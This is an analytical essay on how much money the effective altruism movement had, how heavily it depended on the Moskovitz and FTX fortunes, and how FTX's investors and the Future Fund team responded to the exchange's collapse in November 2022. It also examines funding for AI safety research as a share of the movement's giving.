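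Bankman-Fried's altruism probably made him more memorable and easier to trust, but there is little evidence that any investor would have stayed away without it. FTX was growing very fast in a rising market, and so many investors were willing to accept its terms that it could turn away anyone who asked for a say in how it was run.

### Money in the other direction

There seems to be no record of Sequoia, Paradigm or Temasek giving money to effective altruist charities or to AI risk research.

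Bankman-Fried also put more than half a billion dollars into funds run by Sequoia, Paradigm and others, Clark reported in *FTX’s Bankman-Fried Quietly Invested More than $500 Million in Sequoia*. Firms that owned part of his company were therefore managing his money as well. This is legal and need not have affected anyone's judgement of FTX, but it gave the firms another reason to stay on good terms with him. He had put more than three times as much into their funds as his foundation had given away by September 2022. He was also the only outside investor in FTX Ventures, a $2 billion fund. Its head, Amy Wu, told Fortune (2022) in early November that it had invested nearly half of that in other companies since the start of the year.

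## How much money there was and how few people it came from

Effective altruists' estimates of their movement's wealth soon reflected the prices that venture firms paid for FTX shares. In July 2021, just after the funding round that valued FTX at $18 billion, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours added up the wealth that donors meant to give to effective altruist causes. His total was $46.1 billion, more than four times his guess of about $10 billion for 2015.

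### Where the $46.1 billion came from

| Donors | Billions of dollars | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy | 22.5 | 90% of Moskovitz's $25 billion, as estimated by Forbes |
| FTX founders | 16.5 | Mostly Bankman-Fried's stake at the July 2021 price |
| GiveWell's other donors | 3.3 | $100 million a year, treated as a lump sum |
| Other cryptocurrency donors | 2.0 | A guess, possibly much too low |
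| Founders Pledge | 0.8 | 25% of $3.1 billion pledged |
| Giving What We Can | 0.5 | 20% of $2.3 billion pledged |
| Other medium-sized donors | 0.5 | A guess |
| Total | 46.1 | |

The two largest fortunes make up $39 billion, or 85 per cent of the total. Without FTX it falls to $29.6 billion.

Todd called his figures extremely rough and thought the total could easily be off by $10 billion. At least one row contains an error. At the 4 per cent discount rate he used, the GiveWell donors' future gifts of $100 million a year are worth $2.5 billion today, not the $3.3 billion he listed. In a talk that October, published as 80,000 Hours' *The growth of effective altruism*, he said the figures could easily vary by a factor of five in either direction.

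The FTX row is the weakest of the large ones. Todd valued everything the founders still owned at the price the July investors had paid, which was $900 million for about 5 per cent of the company. He also made hardly any allowance for the FTX team breaking its promises. He assumed that four fifths of the money pledged through Giving What We Can would never arrive, nor would three quarters of the money pledged through Founders Pledge, a charity that asks entrepreneurs to promise part of what they make when they sell their companies, and he took 10 per cent off Moskovitz's wealth. But his $16.5 billion for the FTX team was slightly more than Forbes' estimate of Bankman-Fried's entire fortune, $16.2 billion, because some of Bankman-Fried's colleagues also meant to give.

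By 2021, Moskovitz and Tuna had earned some trust through ten years of grants, while the FTX founders had given only millions a year. The FTX founders' promise was much like the ones Founders Pledge collects, because it involved shares they had not sold. If Todd had counted a quarter of it, as he did for those promises, the FTX row would have been $4.1 billion and the total about $33.7 billion.

### Committed funds and deployed funds

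Todd estimated that the movement gave about $420 million a year, or 0.9 per cent of the committed funds. Open Philanthropy accounted for around 60 per cent of this, GiveWell's other donors for 20 per cent and everyone else for the rest.

Giving had grown about 2.6-fold since 2015, from perhaps $160 million a year, but the committed funds had grown 4.6-fold, mostly because Facebook shares rose and FTX was founded. The share given away each year therefore fell from about 1.6 per cent to 0.9 per cent. The later figure was also low partly because Todd compared 2021 share prices with grants averaged over 2017 to 2019, and because Open Philanthropy had deliberately held its giving steady since 2017 while it hired staff and reviewed its progress.

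Leaders of the movement still thought the rate of giving was too low. At a forum in 2020, their median answer was that donors should give 3 per cent a year, which would have been $1.4 billion based on Todd's total.

In the summer of 2022, Ugarte's *Dissecting EA's Balance Sheet* updated Todd's table and put the total at $43 billion, with less from Moskovitz and more from FTX. Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried still accounted for about four fifths of it. Giving sped up that year, and with the Future Fund now open, Ugarte expected the movement to give about $600 million a year, or 1.4 per cent of the total.

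MacAskill (2022), in *Effective altruism and the current funding situation*, was more optimistic. He guessed that the Future Fund would give $300 million that year and that this might be 30 per cent of the movement's giving, which implies a total of about $1 billion. Open Philanthropy had distributed $500 million by August, according to Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022). GiveWell directed $529 million to charities in 2021, but adding this to Open Philanthropy's figure risks counting some money twice, because Open Philanthropy gives a lot to charities that GiveWell recommends.

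Even $1 billion seemed small to MacAskill, who suggested that the movement should at least spend the return on its wealth. He put that return at about $2 billion a year, assuming 5 per cent growth after inflation. On the same assumption, Bankman-Fried and his co-founder Gary Wang, with an estimated $29.9 billion between them, would have had to give about $1.5 billion a year, five times what MacAskill expected from the Future Fund. An unsold stake in a private company does not pay that return in cash, so to give it away the founders would have had to sell shares or tokens, borrow against them or take money out of the business.

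### The funding overhang

Todd said the movement had a "funding overhang", meaning that it had too few people able to spend all its money well.

In 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, Todd recalls that in 2012 his organisation paid salaries of about £15,000, and an extra $100,000 would have covered four of them. By late 2015, Open Philanthropy expected to give away as much as $8 billion. 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) calculates that using up that money over 40 years would mean spending $600 million a year, made up of $400 million from a 5 per cent return and $200 million from the original sum. Open Philanthropy was then granting tens of millions a year.

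AI safety was one of that article's main examples. The money from Musk and Open Philanthropy had been enough to fund the good proposals FLI received. Todd knew of other rich people, including billionaires, who wanted to pay for safety research but could not find enough researchers. Higher salaries would not have helped much in the short run, because the necessary skills took years to learn and few people were interested. In such a field, one more suitable researcher achieves much more than a donation equal to that researcher's salary.

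In 2021 Todd illustrated the overhang with numbers he called "semi-made-up". He supposed that donors would employ 30 per cent of the movement's members at $100,000 each and could withdraw 2 per cent of the committed funds every year without running out.

| | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Committed funds | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| Members | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Yearly cost of employing 30% of them | $75 million | $225 million |
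| Yearly income from the funds at 2% | $200 million | $1 billion |
| Overhang | $125 million | $775 million |

Without the $16.5 billion from FTX, the 2021 income falls to $670 million and the overhang to $445 million, still more than three times the 2015 figure. So on these numbers the movement would have had an overhang without Bankman-Fried. But the calculation assumes all the money could be spent on any purpose, and many of GiveWell's donors would fund only global health. Todd thought the overhang was mainly in longtermism and in building the movement, the areas where FTX money would have mattered most.

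Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *What I mean by "funding overhang"*, described a flow of people who want to do projects and a flow of money to pay for them. When the two are roughly balanced, more of either gets more work done. When there is far more money than people, extra money helps less, though it can still attract new people or pay for something expensive, such as computing power.

Todd soon regretted the term, because it misled people into thinking that grants were easy to get. Even the Future Fund, which was trying to spend quickly, rejected over 95 per cent of the applications to its first open call. In July 2022, in *Let's stop saying funding overhang*, he proposed talking about the "bar" instead. If funders ranked every project they expect to see over the coming decades by how much good it does per dollar, and paid for them from the top down until the money ran out, the last project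 funded would set the bar. The bar falls when new donors arrive and rises when the stock market crashes.

GiveWell's bar can be measured fairly well because GiveWell compares charities with giving cash to poor people. The least effective charity it would fund was about 10 times as good as cash in 2015, 7 times in 2021 and 8 times in 2022, after markets fell. Todd guessed that the longtermist bar fell much further, from 10 units in 2015 to 2, before rising to 3. If he was right, longtermist funders at the peak were willing to pay five times as much as in 2015 for the same amount of good.

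### How the overhang changed advice on careers and spending

80,000 Hours had been steering people away from earning to give since 2015, and the new money strengthened its case. In 2021 Todd said he would usually rather find one person able to run a large project or judge grants than a donor giving $3 million a year, and often rather than one giving $10 million. He valued people in supporting jobs at $400,000 to $4 million a year, and few people earning to give could give even $400,000.

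Todd called FTX's success "arguably a huge vindication" of earning to give, but he also thought it made earning to give a worse choice for the next person. Each new donor matters less when there is already plenty of money. That advice depended on the value of FTX shares, which could change much faster than people could change careers. Supporting roles were also scarce. Todd estimated that about 240 came up each year, for perhaps 1,000 members who were starting out and wanted that kind of work, and he told everyone to have a backup plan.

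Todd also urged people to think bigger, with "megaprojects" that could use $100 million. Many of the movement's organisations could not have made good use of more than $10 million a year. He cited Bankman-Fried as proof that ambition could work. In his October talk, he said that only about 1,000 people had been seriously basing their careers on effective altruism in 2015, and that one of them was now the richest person in the world under 30. He called those good odds, though one success among 1,000 people is weak evidence about anyone else's chances.

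In 2013 the Centre for Effective Altruism worked in the basement of an Oxford estate agent's office, and its staff ate baguettes with plain hummus for lunch every day. MacAskill had lent it £7,000, his entire savings, so that it could pay them. By 2022 he thought that frugality in everyday spending mattered less and saving time mattered more.

MacAskill gave the example of a retreat that costs $200 per person. If there is more than a one in 500,000 chance that a guest will go on to earn and donate $100 million, the retreat is expected to raise more than it costs. He thought the real chance was far higher. He estimated that the movement had spent roughly $200 million on outreach and similar work and raised more than $30 billion, a return of 150 to 1. Even for someone who doubted there would be another FTX, he estimated that the return would be much better than 10 to 1.

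The calculation is easy to abuse, since almost any expense can be justified by a tiny chance of producing a billionaire. MacAskill knew this and said that overspending could become counterproductive. He argued that someone who lives on rice and beans and gives the rest away is probably sincere, but that it is much harder to tell with someone who flies business class. He worried that signs of luxury would drive away the idealistic students the movement most wanted. The 150 to 1 figure was also weak because it counted paper wealth as money already raised.

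### Money for AI risk research

Dylan Matthews worried in 2015 that effective altruism was turning into a way to fund computer science, but AI later accounted for a larger share of the movement's most committed members than of its donations. According to 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), AI risk received about $40 million of the $416 million that effective altruists gave in 2019, or about a tenth. Global health received $185 million, farm animal welfare $55 million and biosecurity $41 million. Among the most committed members, however, 18 per cent worked on AI and only 6 per cent on global poverty. A bednet charity can hire experienced aid workers from outside the movement, whereas AI safety had hardly any established profession to recruit from.

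The field had grown quickly from a very low base. Farquhar (2017), in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, put its funding at about $6.6 million in 2016, with the largest share going to MIRI. The main grants and gifts, shown in the table in millions of dollars, came in bursts.

| Year | Open Philanthropy's best-known AI grants | Musk, through FLI | Largest cryptocurrency gifts to MIRI | Future Fund |
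|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1.2 | about 5.3 | – | – |
| 2016 | 6.1 | – | – | – |
| 2017 | 33.8 | – | 1.8 | – |
| 2018 | – | 2.0 | – | – |
| 2019 | 57.9 | – | – | – |
| 2020 | 7.7 | – | – | – |
| 2021 | 58.9 | – | 20.0 | – |
| 2022 | – | – | – | about 32 |

The table leaves out Open Philanthropy's many smaller AI grants and its 2018 grant to Bostrom's institute, which paid for more than AI research, so a dash does not mean that a funder gave nothing. The Future Fund figure is an estimate from its grants database for February to August 2022, and some of that money may never have reached the recipients.

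Funding was also steadier from year to year than it looks in the table, which counts each grant in full in the year it was awarded. Open Philanthropy's largest grants each covered several years, so in 2018, when its column is empty, earlier awards were still partly funding OpenAI, MIRI and the Berkeley centre. The listed grants for 2017 to 2019 average $30.5 million a year. That is about three quarters of the $40 million that 80,000 Hours estimated for the whole movement, using the same three-year averaging for Open Philanthropy's share.

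The funders' full grant databases give larger totals. By the end of 2022, Open Philanthropy had given roughly $290 million for AI safety. Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund had given at most about $23 million since 2019. Tallinn had also funded grants through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity for supporting researchers that *Timeline of AI safety* dates to 2017. The Long-Term Future Fund, which opened the same year and takes donations from the public, had given around $6 million, typically in grants of about $25,000 to individuals and small groups.

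Adding the last three columns of the table to these totals gives about $380 million, of which Open Philanthropy supplied roughly three quarters. This sum counts some money twice because, for example, Open Philanthropy provided about 40 per cent of the Long-Term Future Fund's income in 2022.

The table leaves out Buterin's 2021 gift to FLI because FLI soon passed most of the money to other charities, so including it would overstate how much was available for AI risk research. FLI got roughly $500 million for his tokens, more than all of these funders together had given to AI safety since 2015. The table also leaves out Musk's $38 million for OpenAI, because most of OpenAI's work was on making AI more capable.

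The totals also exclude what AI companies spent on their own safety teams. If a company employs 20 safety researchers at $300,000 each, and offices, benefits and computing double the cost, the team costs $12 million a year. Three such teams would cost $36 million, nearly as much as effective altruists gave to the whole field in 2019. The totals leave out ordinary university research too. Governments fund a lot of work on making AI reliable or easier to understand, though people disagree about how much of it helps with the dangers of far more capable systems.

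### How rich was Moskovitz?

Even the larger and safer of the two fortunes was hard to measure. In November 2022 Forbes estimated Moskovitz's wealth at about $5.8 billion and Bloomberg at about $11.3 billion. Karnofsky, quoted by Sempere, wrote that public reports substantially understated the money available to Open Philanthropy, partly because they left out money already in foundations. He added that shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, were a smaller part of the couple's portfolio than some people assumed.

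Moskovitz corrected this in turn, writing that Bloomberg's figure was pretty close, apart from the $3 billion or so in foundations, while the Forbes figure was about half of Bloomberg's. His account implies roughly $14.3 billion, two and a half times what Forbes had published. Updating Todd's table that month would have shown that the movement's wealth had fallen by about 70 per cent using the Forbes figure, or about 55 per cent using Moskovitz's account.

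Sempere thought the movement's wealth had "in some sense" peaked at close to $50 billion. That may be a little high, because Moskovitz's and Bankman-Fried's fortunes did not peak at the same time. Moskovitz's peaked in 2021, while Forbes' $24 billion estimate for Bankman-Fried dates from 2022, when technology shares were already falling.

Sempere also compared Moskovitz's wealth with Open Philanthropy's grants year by year and found little connection. Because the couple gave away only a small part of their fortune each year and had already put billions into foundations, their grants did not have to rise and fall with the market. The FTX Foundation had no such history, and its money depended on a three-year-old company.

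### Warnings about depending on two fortunes

Todd warned in July 2021 that FTX could easily lose 80 per cent of its value if the market crashed or a competitor displaced it. A fall of that size would have cut the founders' $16.5 billion to $3.3 billion and the movement's total to $32.9 billion.

He also advised ordinary donors to invest their own savings in things that were unlikely to fall at the same time as Facebook, FTX or Ethereum. By his estimate, Ethereum and FTX shares were about five times as volatile as Facebook shares. If the $18.5 billion from FTX and the other cryptocurrency donors is given five times the weight, it makes up about 80 per cent of the combined risk in the three largest technology and cryptocurrency rows of his table, but less than half of their value. The advice was sound, but people with a few thousand dollars to invest could hardly offset much of that risk.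 The founders could have reduced it by selling their holdings, though this would probably have pushed the price down.

In May 2022 MacAskill similarly warned that the movement's funds could fall a lot within five years, "especially if FTX crashes". Both men were right that the money was at risk, but they were thinking of falling prices, and in Todd's bad case the founders would still have had billions to give. *Facebook co-founder blames Sam Bankman-Fried’s ‘effective altruism’ mindset for FTX troubles* (Beaty and Gamboa, 2022) reported that by 14 November Bankman-Fried's fortune had "all but evaporated".

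MacAskill also worried that, with only a few rich funders, researchers could come to believe whatever helped them get grants, and some views could spread mainly because a donor liked them. He wanted more funders with different outlooks, so that someone with an unpopular idea would have several places to apply.

Bankman-Fried's arrival made the movement less dependent on any one fortune, at least on paper. Moskovitz and Tuna accounted for 49 per cent of the money in Todd's table, and would have accounted for 76 per cent without FTX. Until FTX succeeded, a change in the couple's interests or a bad year for Facebook could have removed most of the money. MacAskill had not known whether the couple were a fluke, and he took the appearance of a second huge donor as a sign that there would be more.

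Small donors could not have filled the gap. Todd valued all the pledges made through Giving What We Can at $0.5 billion, about 2% of what he expected from one couple. MacAskill calculated that if Bankman-Fried gave his whole fortune and the rest of the 7,000 members never gave anything, the average pledge would be worth $2 million. Toby Ord had once estimated $70,000, and some people had thought even that too optimistic. MacAskill was arguing, correctly, that cautious estimates can miss rare, enormous successes. But all the money in his example comes from one man, so the average pledge would be worth nothing if he lost his fortune.

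The more practical question was how quickly to build on wealth that nobody had yet turned into cash. People who changed careers or founded organisations because Bankman-Fried was worth $24 billion were relying on asset prices that could still fall, whereas MIRI had already sold its MKR tokens.

Todd left several sympathetic billionaires out of his count, including Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn and Bill Gates. Hoffman had donated to the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford. Gates funds many things that effective altruists would endorse but does not give in the movement's name. His foundation distributes about $6 billion a year, roughly 14 times Todd's estimate for the entire movement, so including it would have made everyone else's giving look small. Todd also knew of a new donor who was likely to give about $100 million a year to longtermist causes. MacAskill added an unnamed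 person earning to give, unconnected with FTX and worth over $1 billion, and about ten signatories of the Giving Pledge who were at least somewhat sympathetic to effective altruism or longtermism. More donors would have made the movement less dependent on any one person's promises, but Hoffman and Gates had also made their money in technology.

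## Investors' first steps away from Bankman-Fried in late 2022

FTX shares made up more than a third of the wealth Todd counted for effective altruism in 2021. They became worthless in November 2022, within ten days of the first serious public doubts about FTX's finances. FTX's investors mostly responded by telling their own backers that the loss was small. They said little about Bankman-Fried at first, and the largest do not seem to have mentioned effective altruism.

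### The run on FTX

On 2 November the news site CoinDesk published the story that "poked the first holes in FTX's balance sheet" (Mathews 2023, *Sam Bankman-Fried’s guilty verdict should be a lesson for us all*). That weekend Changpeng Zhao, head of the rival exchange Binance, tweeted that he was selling his FTX-linked coins, and customers rushed to withdraw their money.

An exchange that still holds all its customers' deposits can survive a run by returning them. But FTX had lent billions of dollars to Alameda, which used the money for risky bets, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Mollman. Bankman-Fried had also used FTT, FTX's own token, to prop up the balance sheet. As the price of FTT fell, more customers became alarmed, and the assets meant to cover their withdrawals shrank.

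On Tuesday 8 November, Binance signed a non-binding letter of intent to buy FTX. It withdrew the next day, citing the findings of its review of FTX, news reports of "mishandled customer funds" and alleged investigations by American agencies. The same day, Bankman-Fried told investors that he needed emergency funding to cover a shortfall of up to $8 billion, according to *Sequoia Capital marks its FTX investment down to zero dollars* (Loizos, 2022).

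Sequoia had already removed the link to its admiring profile of Bankman-Fried from its homepage by 11:19 a.m. Californian time on 9 November, according to archived copies that Romer checked. That evening it sent its limited partners a letter about FTX and posted the letter on Twitter. The Block's *Sequoia says its investment in FTX is now worthless* (2022) reported the news by 6:52 p.m. The profile was still online just after midnight, and Sequoia Capital (2022) says it took the page down that morning.

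The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November. On 11 November Bankman-Fried stepped down as chief executive and FTX filed for bankruptcy. On 22 December he appeared in a New York court to face criminal charges.

### Sequoia's letter

Sequoia wrote to its limited partners, "In recent days, a liquidity crunch has created solvency risk for FTX." A company has a liquidity problem when it cannot raise cash fast enough, and a solvency problem when it owes more than it owns. Sequoia's wording made the trouble sound like a sudden shortage of cash, although Binance had cited reports of mishandled customer money that same day. Sequoia did not mention the customers or Bankman-Fried in the letter.

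Sequoia spent most of the letter explaining how little the loss mattered. It had put $150 million into FTX and FTX US from its Global Growth Fund III and $63.5 million from a second fund, and it valued all of this at zero. The $150 million was less than 3 per cent of what limited partners had committed to the first fund, and the $63.5 million was less than 1 per cent of the second fund's portfolio. Sequoia added that about $7.5 billion of gains in the first fund offset the loss there.

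A footnote divides the $7.5 billion into $1.7 billion of realised gains and $5.8 billion of unrealised gains on shares the fund still held. Sequoia calculated these figures as of 30 September, when FTX still looked valuable, so the $5.8 billion may have included some gains on FTX itself. This makes little difference to the argument, because the realised gains alone were about eleven times the $150 million.

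Sequoia's FTX stake seems unlikely to have been among the largest unrealised gains in the firm's 50 years, though Loizos thought it probably was. FTX's valuation had not doubled between Sequoia's purchase and the last funding round, and according to the letter FTX was not one of the fund's ten largest positions.

Sequoia also defended its decision to invest, saying that it had put FTX through "a rigorous diligence process" and that FTX had revenue of about $1 billion and operating income of more than $250 million in 2021. These figures are weak evidence of rigorous diligence, because Sequoia invested in July 2021, when nearly half the year remained, and profits do not show whether a company is keeping its customers' deposits safe. Sequoia also invested less than three weeks after its partners first spoke to Bankman-Fried.

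Loizos thought it unusual for Sequoia to publish such a letter, and took it as a sign that the firm wanted to get as far from FTX as possible. Sequoia said on its web page about FTX that its duty was to its limited partners, while FTX's was first to its customers and then to its shareholders. This fairly describes a venture firm's legal position, but seven weeks earlier Sequoia had published an article encouraging readers to trust Bankman-Fried with their money, and some of those readers may well have been FTX customers.

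### What a write-down admits

A firm writes a holding down to zero when it no longer expects the shares to be worth anything. It still owns the shares and can raise their recorded value if money is recovered.

A bankrupt company has to pay its customers and other creditors before its shareholders get anything. If an exchange has $5 billion left and owes $13 billion, a gap of the size reported at FTX, its shares are worthless whether it lost the money through fraud or bad luck. Sequoia could therefore write off its stake on 9 November without taking a view on whether anyone had committed fraud. The write-off was also not an admission that Sequoia had vetted FTX badly, since venture firms routinely write off companies that fail honestly.

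### What other investors said

SoftBank was due to report its quarterly results on 11 November, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy. Its finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, said it had invested $100 million in FTX and called the amount "not material", according to Forkast. *SoftBank reports Q2 profit but announces more Vision Fund pain* (Takenaka, 2022) cites a source close to the company who told Reuters that the true figure was slightly lower and that SoftBank would write the investment down to zero. Goto's description was reasonable, since SoftBank's Vision Fund had just lost $9.75 billion in three months, nearly a hundred times what it had put into FTX.

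Paradigm privately told its limited partners that it had marked its stake down to zero, and its co-founder Matt Huang then said so in public. He was more openly sorry than Sequoia had been in its letter. According to The Block's *Paradigm founder feels 'deep regret' over FTX investment*, he regretted backing a founder and a company "who ultimately did not align with crypto's values". He added that Paradigm had never traded on FTX or bought FTT, and that the investment was a small part of its assets. The Block put the loss at $290 million, but the figure given at the 2023 trial was $278 million.

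Huang was also defending cryptocurrency, Paradigm's own industry, whose values he accused Bankman-Fried of betraying. He argued that decentralised finance, in which people trade through public software instead of handing their money to a company, could solve the problems that FTX had exposed.

Temasek waited until 17 November and gave the fullest account. It wrote off its entire investment of $210 million in FTX and $65 million in FTX US, "irrespective of the outcome" of the bankruptcy, and noted that the total was only 0.09 per cent of its portfolio. It also said that its belief in Bankman-Fried's "actions, judgment and leadership" appeared to have been misplaced, which was more than Sequoia had yet said about him in public.

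Temasek answers to the government of Singapore, so it had to explain its investment publicly, not just in a letter to private backers. On 26 November it published answers to further questions. It said that an outside investor with limited information can miss "a well-concealed fraud by a small group of people". It also disclosed that its checks had found gaps in FTX's leadership, which it had urged FTX to fill, and that an independent team was reviewing the investment. Two days later the finance minister, Lawrence Wong, confirmed the size of the loss in reply to a parliamentary question, published as *Value of Temasek Holdings' Investments in FTX and its Subsidiaries* (2022).

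### Sequoia apologises

Sequoia's partners apologised to their limited partners on a call on 22 November and said they believed Bankman-Fried had misled them. Roelof Botha, the firm's global leader, opened the call, and Alfred Lin, who had led the investment, gave an update on FTX. According to Bloomberg's *Sequoia Capital regrets backing FTX but defends vetting process*, the partners had asked several times about FTX's relationship with Alameda. Sequoia had received assurances as recently as May that the two companies were separate and that FTX's funds were not financing Alameda.

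The partners still defended their vetting of FTX, but they disclosed that the financial statements Sequoia had reviewed in July 2021 were unaudited. They promised to do better, and one suggested having a Big Four accounting firm audit start-ups' accounts, according to The Block's *Sequoia Capital apologizes to investors after $150 million FTX loss* (2022). An audit would have been an improvement, but it might not have prevented their loss. Temasek had reviewed an audited statement and also asked about Alameda, and it lost more than Sequoia did.

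At least one Sequoia partner, Doug Leone, did not sound contrite. He told a conference in Europe that FTX's collapse was like having a child, because "you forget the pain" within months. The Information called the comparison strange and inappropriate.

In Loizos's *Sequoia Capital’s Alfred Lin in his first public interview*, from January 2023, Lin said he was most troubled that he had worked with Bankman-Fried for a year and a half after investing and had not seen the problem. After the verdict that November, Mathews reported, Lin wrote that a review of Sequoia's due diligence had concluded that "we had been deliberately misled and lied to".

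### What the investors were disowning

| Investor | Written off | How it described the size | On Bankman-Fried | On its own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paradigm | $278 million | A small part of its assets | Did not share "crypto's values" | "Deep regret" |
| Temasek | $275 million | 0.09% of its portfolio | Its belief in him "misplaced" | Defended its checks and began a review |
| Sequoia | $213.5 million | Under 3% of one fund and 1% of another | Misled the firm | Defended its checks, apologised and promised better ones |
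| SoftBank | About $100 million | "Not material" | – | – |

All four investors wrote off their stakes in FTX, and three later criticised Bankman-Fried. Sequoia did so only the second time it commented, after two weeks of reports about customers' money. Neither effective altruism nor AI risk research is mentioned in Sequoia's letter, Temasek's long answers, or Huang's comments as reported by The Block.

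This is roughly what one would expect from firms that had invested in an exchange because it was growing quickly. They had made no gifts to the effective altruism movement and had no reason to tell limited partners what they thought of its philosophy. Sequoia is a partial exception, because its profile of Bankman-Fried had used effective altruism to recommend him. It withdrew the profile without explaining what was wrong with it. A later note on its website gave only the date of the removal, which fell between the letter and the bankruptcy.

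Others were less willing to treat the losses as bad luck. Jesse Powell, a co-founder of the rival exchange Kraken, tweeted on 10 November that venture firms had written cheques "blindly" because FTX's revenues were strong. In a post quoted by CryptoSlate, he wrote that they had never asked whether the business depended on misusing customers' funds. Powell overstated his case, since Temasek and Sequoia had both asked about Alameda, but he was right that FTX's revenue appealed to investors. Sequoia had cited it in its own defence the night before.

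A week later Carpenter (2022), in *Tech venture capital fueled FTX's rise*, argued that the venture firms were not victims and bore some of the responsibility. But on 30 November Bankman-Fried told a New York Times conference that he did not think his investors "bear responsibility" (Fortune, 2022). Alexander Pack, who had turned down Alameda years before, was also fairly forgiving of the investors, and said it is hard to deal with a founder who is "lying through his teeth to you".

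### The end of the Future Fund

The people who had been giving away Bankman-Fried's money broke with him sooner than most of his investors did. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, posted on 10 November, Nick Beckstead, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Avital Balwit, Ketan Ramakrishnan and William MacAskill wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that funded the grants. They also condemned any deception by FTX's leaders, while Sequoia had so far spoken only of a liquidity crunch.

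They also warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. An organisation that had hired people in expectation of a Future Fund grant now had salaries to pay and no money coming in. The fund's staff, who might have helped, had just lost their own jobs, and the signatories could only offer to answer questions in a personal capacity.

Bankman-Fried's other charities were in the same position. One of them, Building a Stronger Future, had granted the investigative news organisation ProPublica $5 million to report on pandemic preparedness. ProPublica had received a third of the money in February and expected the rest by 2024. According to Beaty and Gamboa, the foundation put the remaining $3.3 million or so on hold, and ProPublica said it would carry on with other resources.

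American bankruptcy law lets the people running a failed company's estate recover some payments made before the filing, including certain gifts the company made while insolvent. A charity might therefore have to repay a grant it had already spent.

Losing Bankman-Fried left longtermist projects short of both money and people to assess them. Moskovitz and Tuna were the obvious people to replace his funding, but Karnofsky wrote that month that Open Philanthropy's available capital had also fallen over the past year. Sempere was unsure whether its staff could or would assess an extra $100 million of grants a year.

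### MacAskill's reaction, and the questions he left open

MacAskill went further in a Twitter thread on 11 November, which he reposted as *A personal statement on FTX* (2022). He thought it more likely than not that FTX's leaders had used customer deposits to bail out Alameda. If so, he wrote, they had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community", which had always stressed honesty and ordinary moral limits. He described his rage at Bankman-Fried and his "self-hatred for falling for this deception". He said that, apart from a short resignation email, he had not been in contact with anyone at FTX outside the Future Fund.

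He wrote that some of the goodwill towards FTX came from its association with ideas he had spent his career promoting, and added, "If that goodwill laundered fraud, I am ashamed." He had once thought people were unlikely to misuse effective altruism in harmful ways, but now said he had probably been wrong. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, who had given Bankman-Fried a warm interview in the spring, was blunter in *My reaction to FTX* (2022), calling trading with depositors' money without telling them "grossly immoral".

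In the most popular reply to MacAskill, a commenter asked for facts rather than feelings, specifically what checks MacAskill had made before joining the Future Fund and whether he had known about the 2018 dispute at Alameda. MacAskill had discussed those complaints with Bankman-Fried at the time but did not mention them in the thread. Another commenter asked why he had tried to bring Bankman-Fried into Musk's purchase of Twitter.

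Some members thought these questions were unfair. One wrote that professional traders could have made billions by spotting the fraud, so nobody should expect an unpaid adviser to have done better. Another replied that MacAskill and his colleagues knew more than traders did about Bankman-Fried's character and his relations with the people around him, even if traders may know more about balance sheets. The second argument seems better, because MacAskill had heard former colleagues describe how Bankman-Fried treated rules and other people's money, though he could hardly have found the missing deposits.

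In August, one commenter had asked a friend who traded cryptocurrency about Bankman-Fried. The friend found him "a bit evil" and warned that FTX and Alameda were barely separate, but he kept trading on FTX and lost most of his savings.

### Who blamed effective altruism

Powell was among the first technology figures to mention effective altruism when criticizing Bankman-Fried. His list of "red flags", quoted by CryptoPotato, included "EA virtue signaling" alongside political donations, expensive sports deals and a taste for flattering press coverage. He was accusing Bankman-Fried of using effective altruism as advertising, to look good and win approval, which does not imply that the philosophy itself was at fault.

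Moskovitz, the movement's largest remaining donor, made a more serious charge. Within days of the bankruptcy, he tweeted that effective altruism had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's unethical behaviour or "provided a convenient rationalization for such actions", and added, "Either is bad." The ideas would be a cause of the fraud in the first case, but in the second Bankman-Fried might have done the same thing anyway and merely found it easier to excuse. Moskovitz did not say which he believed, and the tweet did not announce any change in his giving.

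Members of the movement disagreed about whether to accept any blame. The forum post *Who's at fault for FTX's wrongdoing* describes a hypothetical in which Bankman-Fried was a devoted fan of the fantasy novelist Naomi Novik, whose books also promote doing the right thing. Nobody would think Novik had to repay FTX's customers out of her royalties. The comparison is a good argument against holding thinkers responsible for all their admirers. But people in effective altruism had advised Bankman-Fried on his career, staffed his first company and helped give away his money, none of which Novik had done.

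In the comments under the Future Fund's resignation letter, a former Alameda employee who had clashed badly with Bankman-Fried in 2018 recalled his disregard for legal safeguards and his belief that rules did not apply to him. Despite their conflict, the commenter did not think his flaws were "at all a function of EA". The commenter suspected that he had always cared more about power than about doing good, but warned readers not to put much weight on that guess.

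Bankman-Fried himself made it harder to tell whether his commitment to effective altruism had been sincere. On 15 November he told a Vox reporter in private messages that seeming ethical was partly a matter of reputation, and described a "dumb game we woke Westerners play" of saying the right things to be liked. Tiku (2022), in *The do-gooder movement that shielded Sam Bankman-Fried from scrutiny*, took him to be denying that he had ever truly been an adherent, perhaps to protect the movement. He had little credibility by then. But he had been giving away half his salary at Jane Street years before he had a public reputation to protect, which is hard to explain if his commitment was entirely an act.

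Tiku argued that Bankman-Fried's closeness to effective altruism had often deflected the scrutiny that a young man getting rich offshore would normally face. This is more convincing as an account of journalists and the movement's own members than of the venture firms, which had talked mainly about growth. She was also one of the few writers that month to mention AI, writing that technology billionaires had helped shift the movement from helping the poor towards "more theoretical risks". So the doubts about AI risk work came from the press and established critics rather than from FTX's investors.

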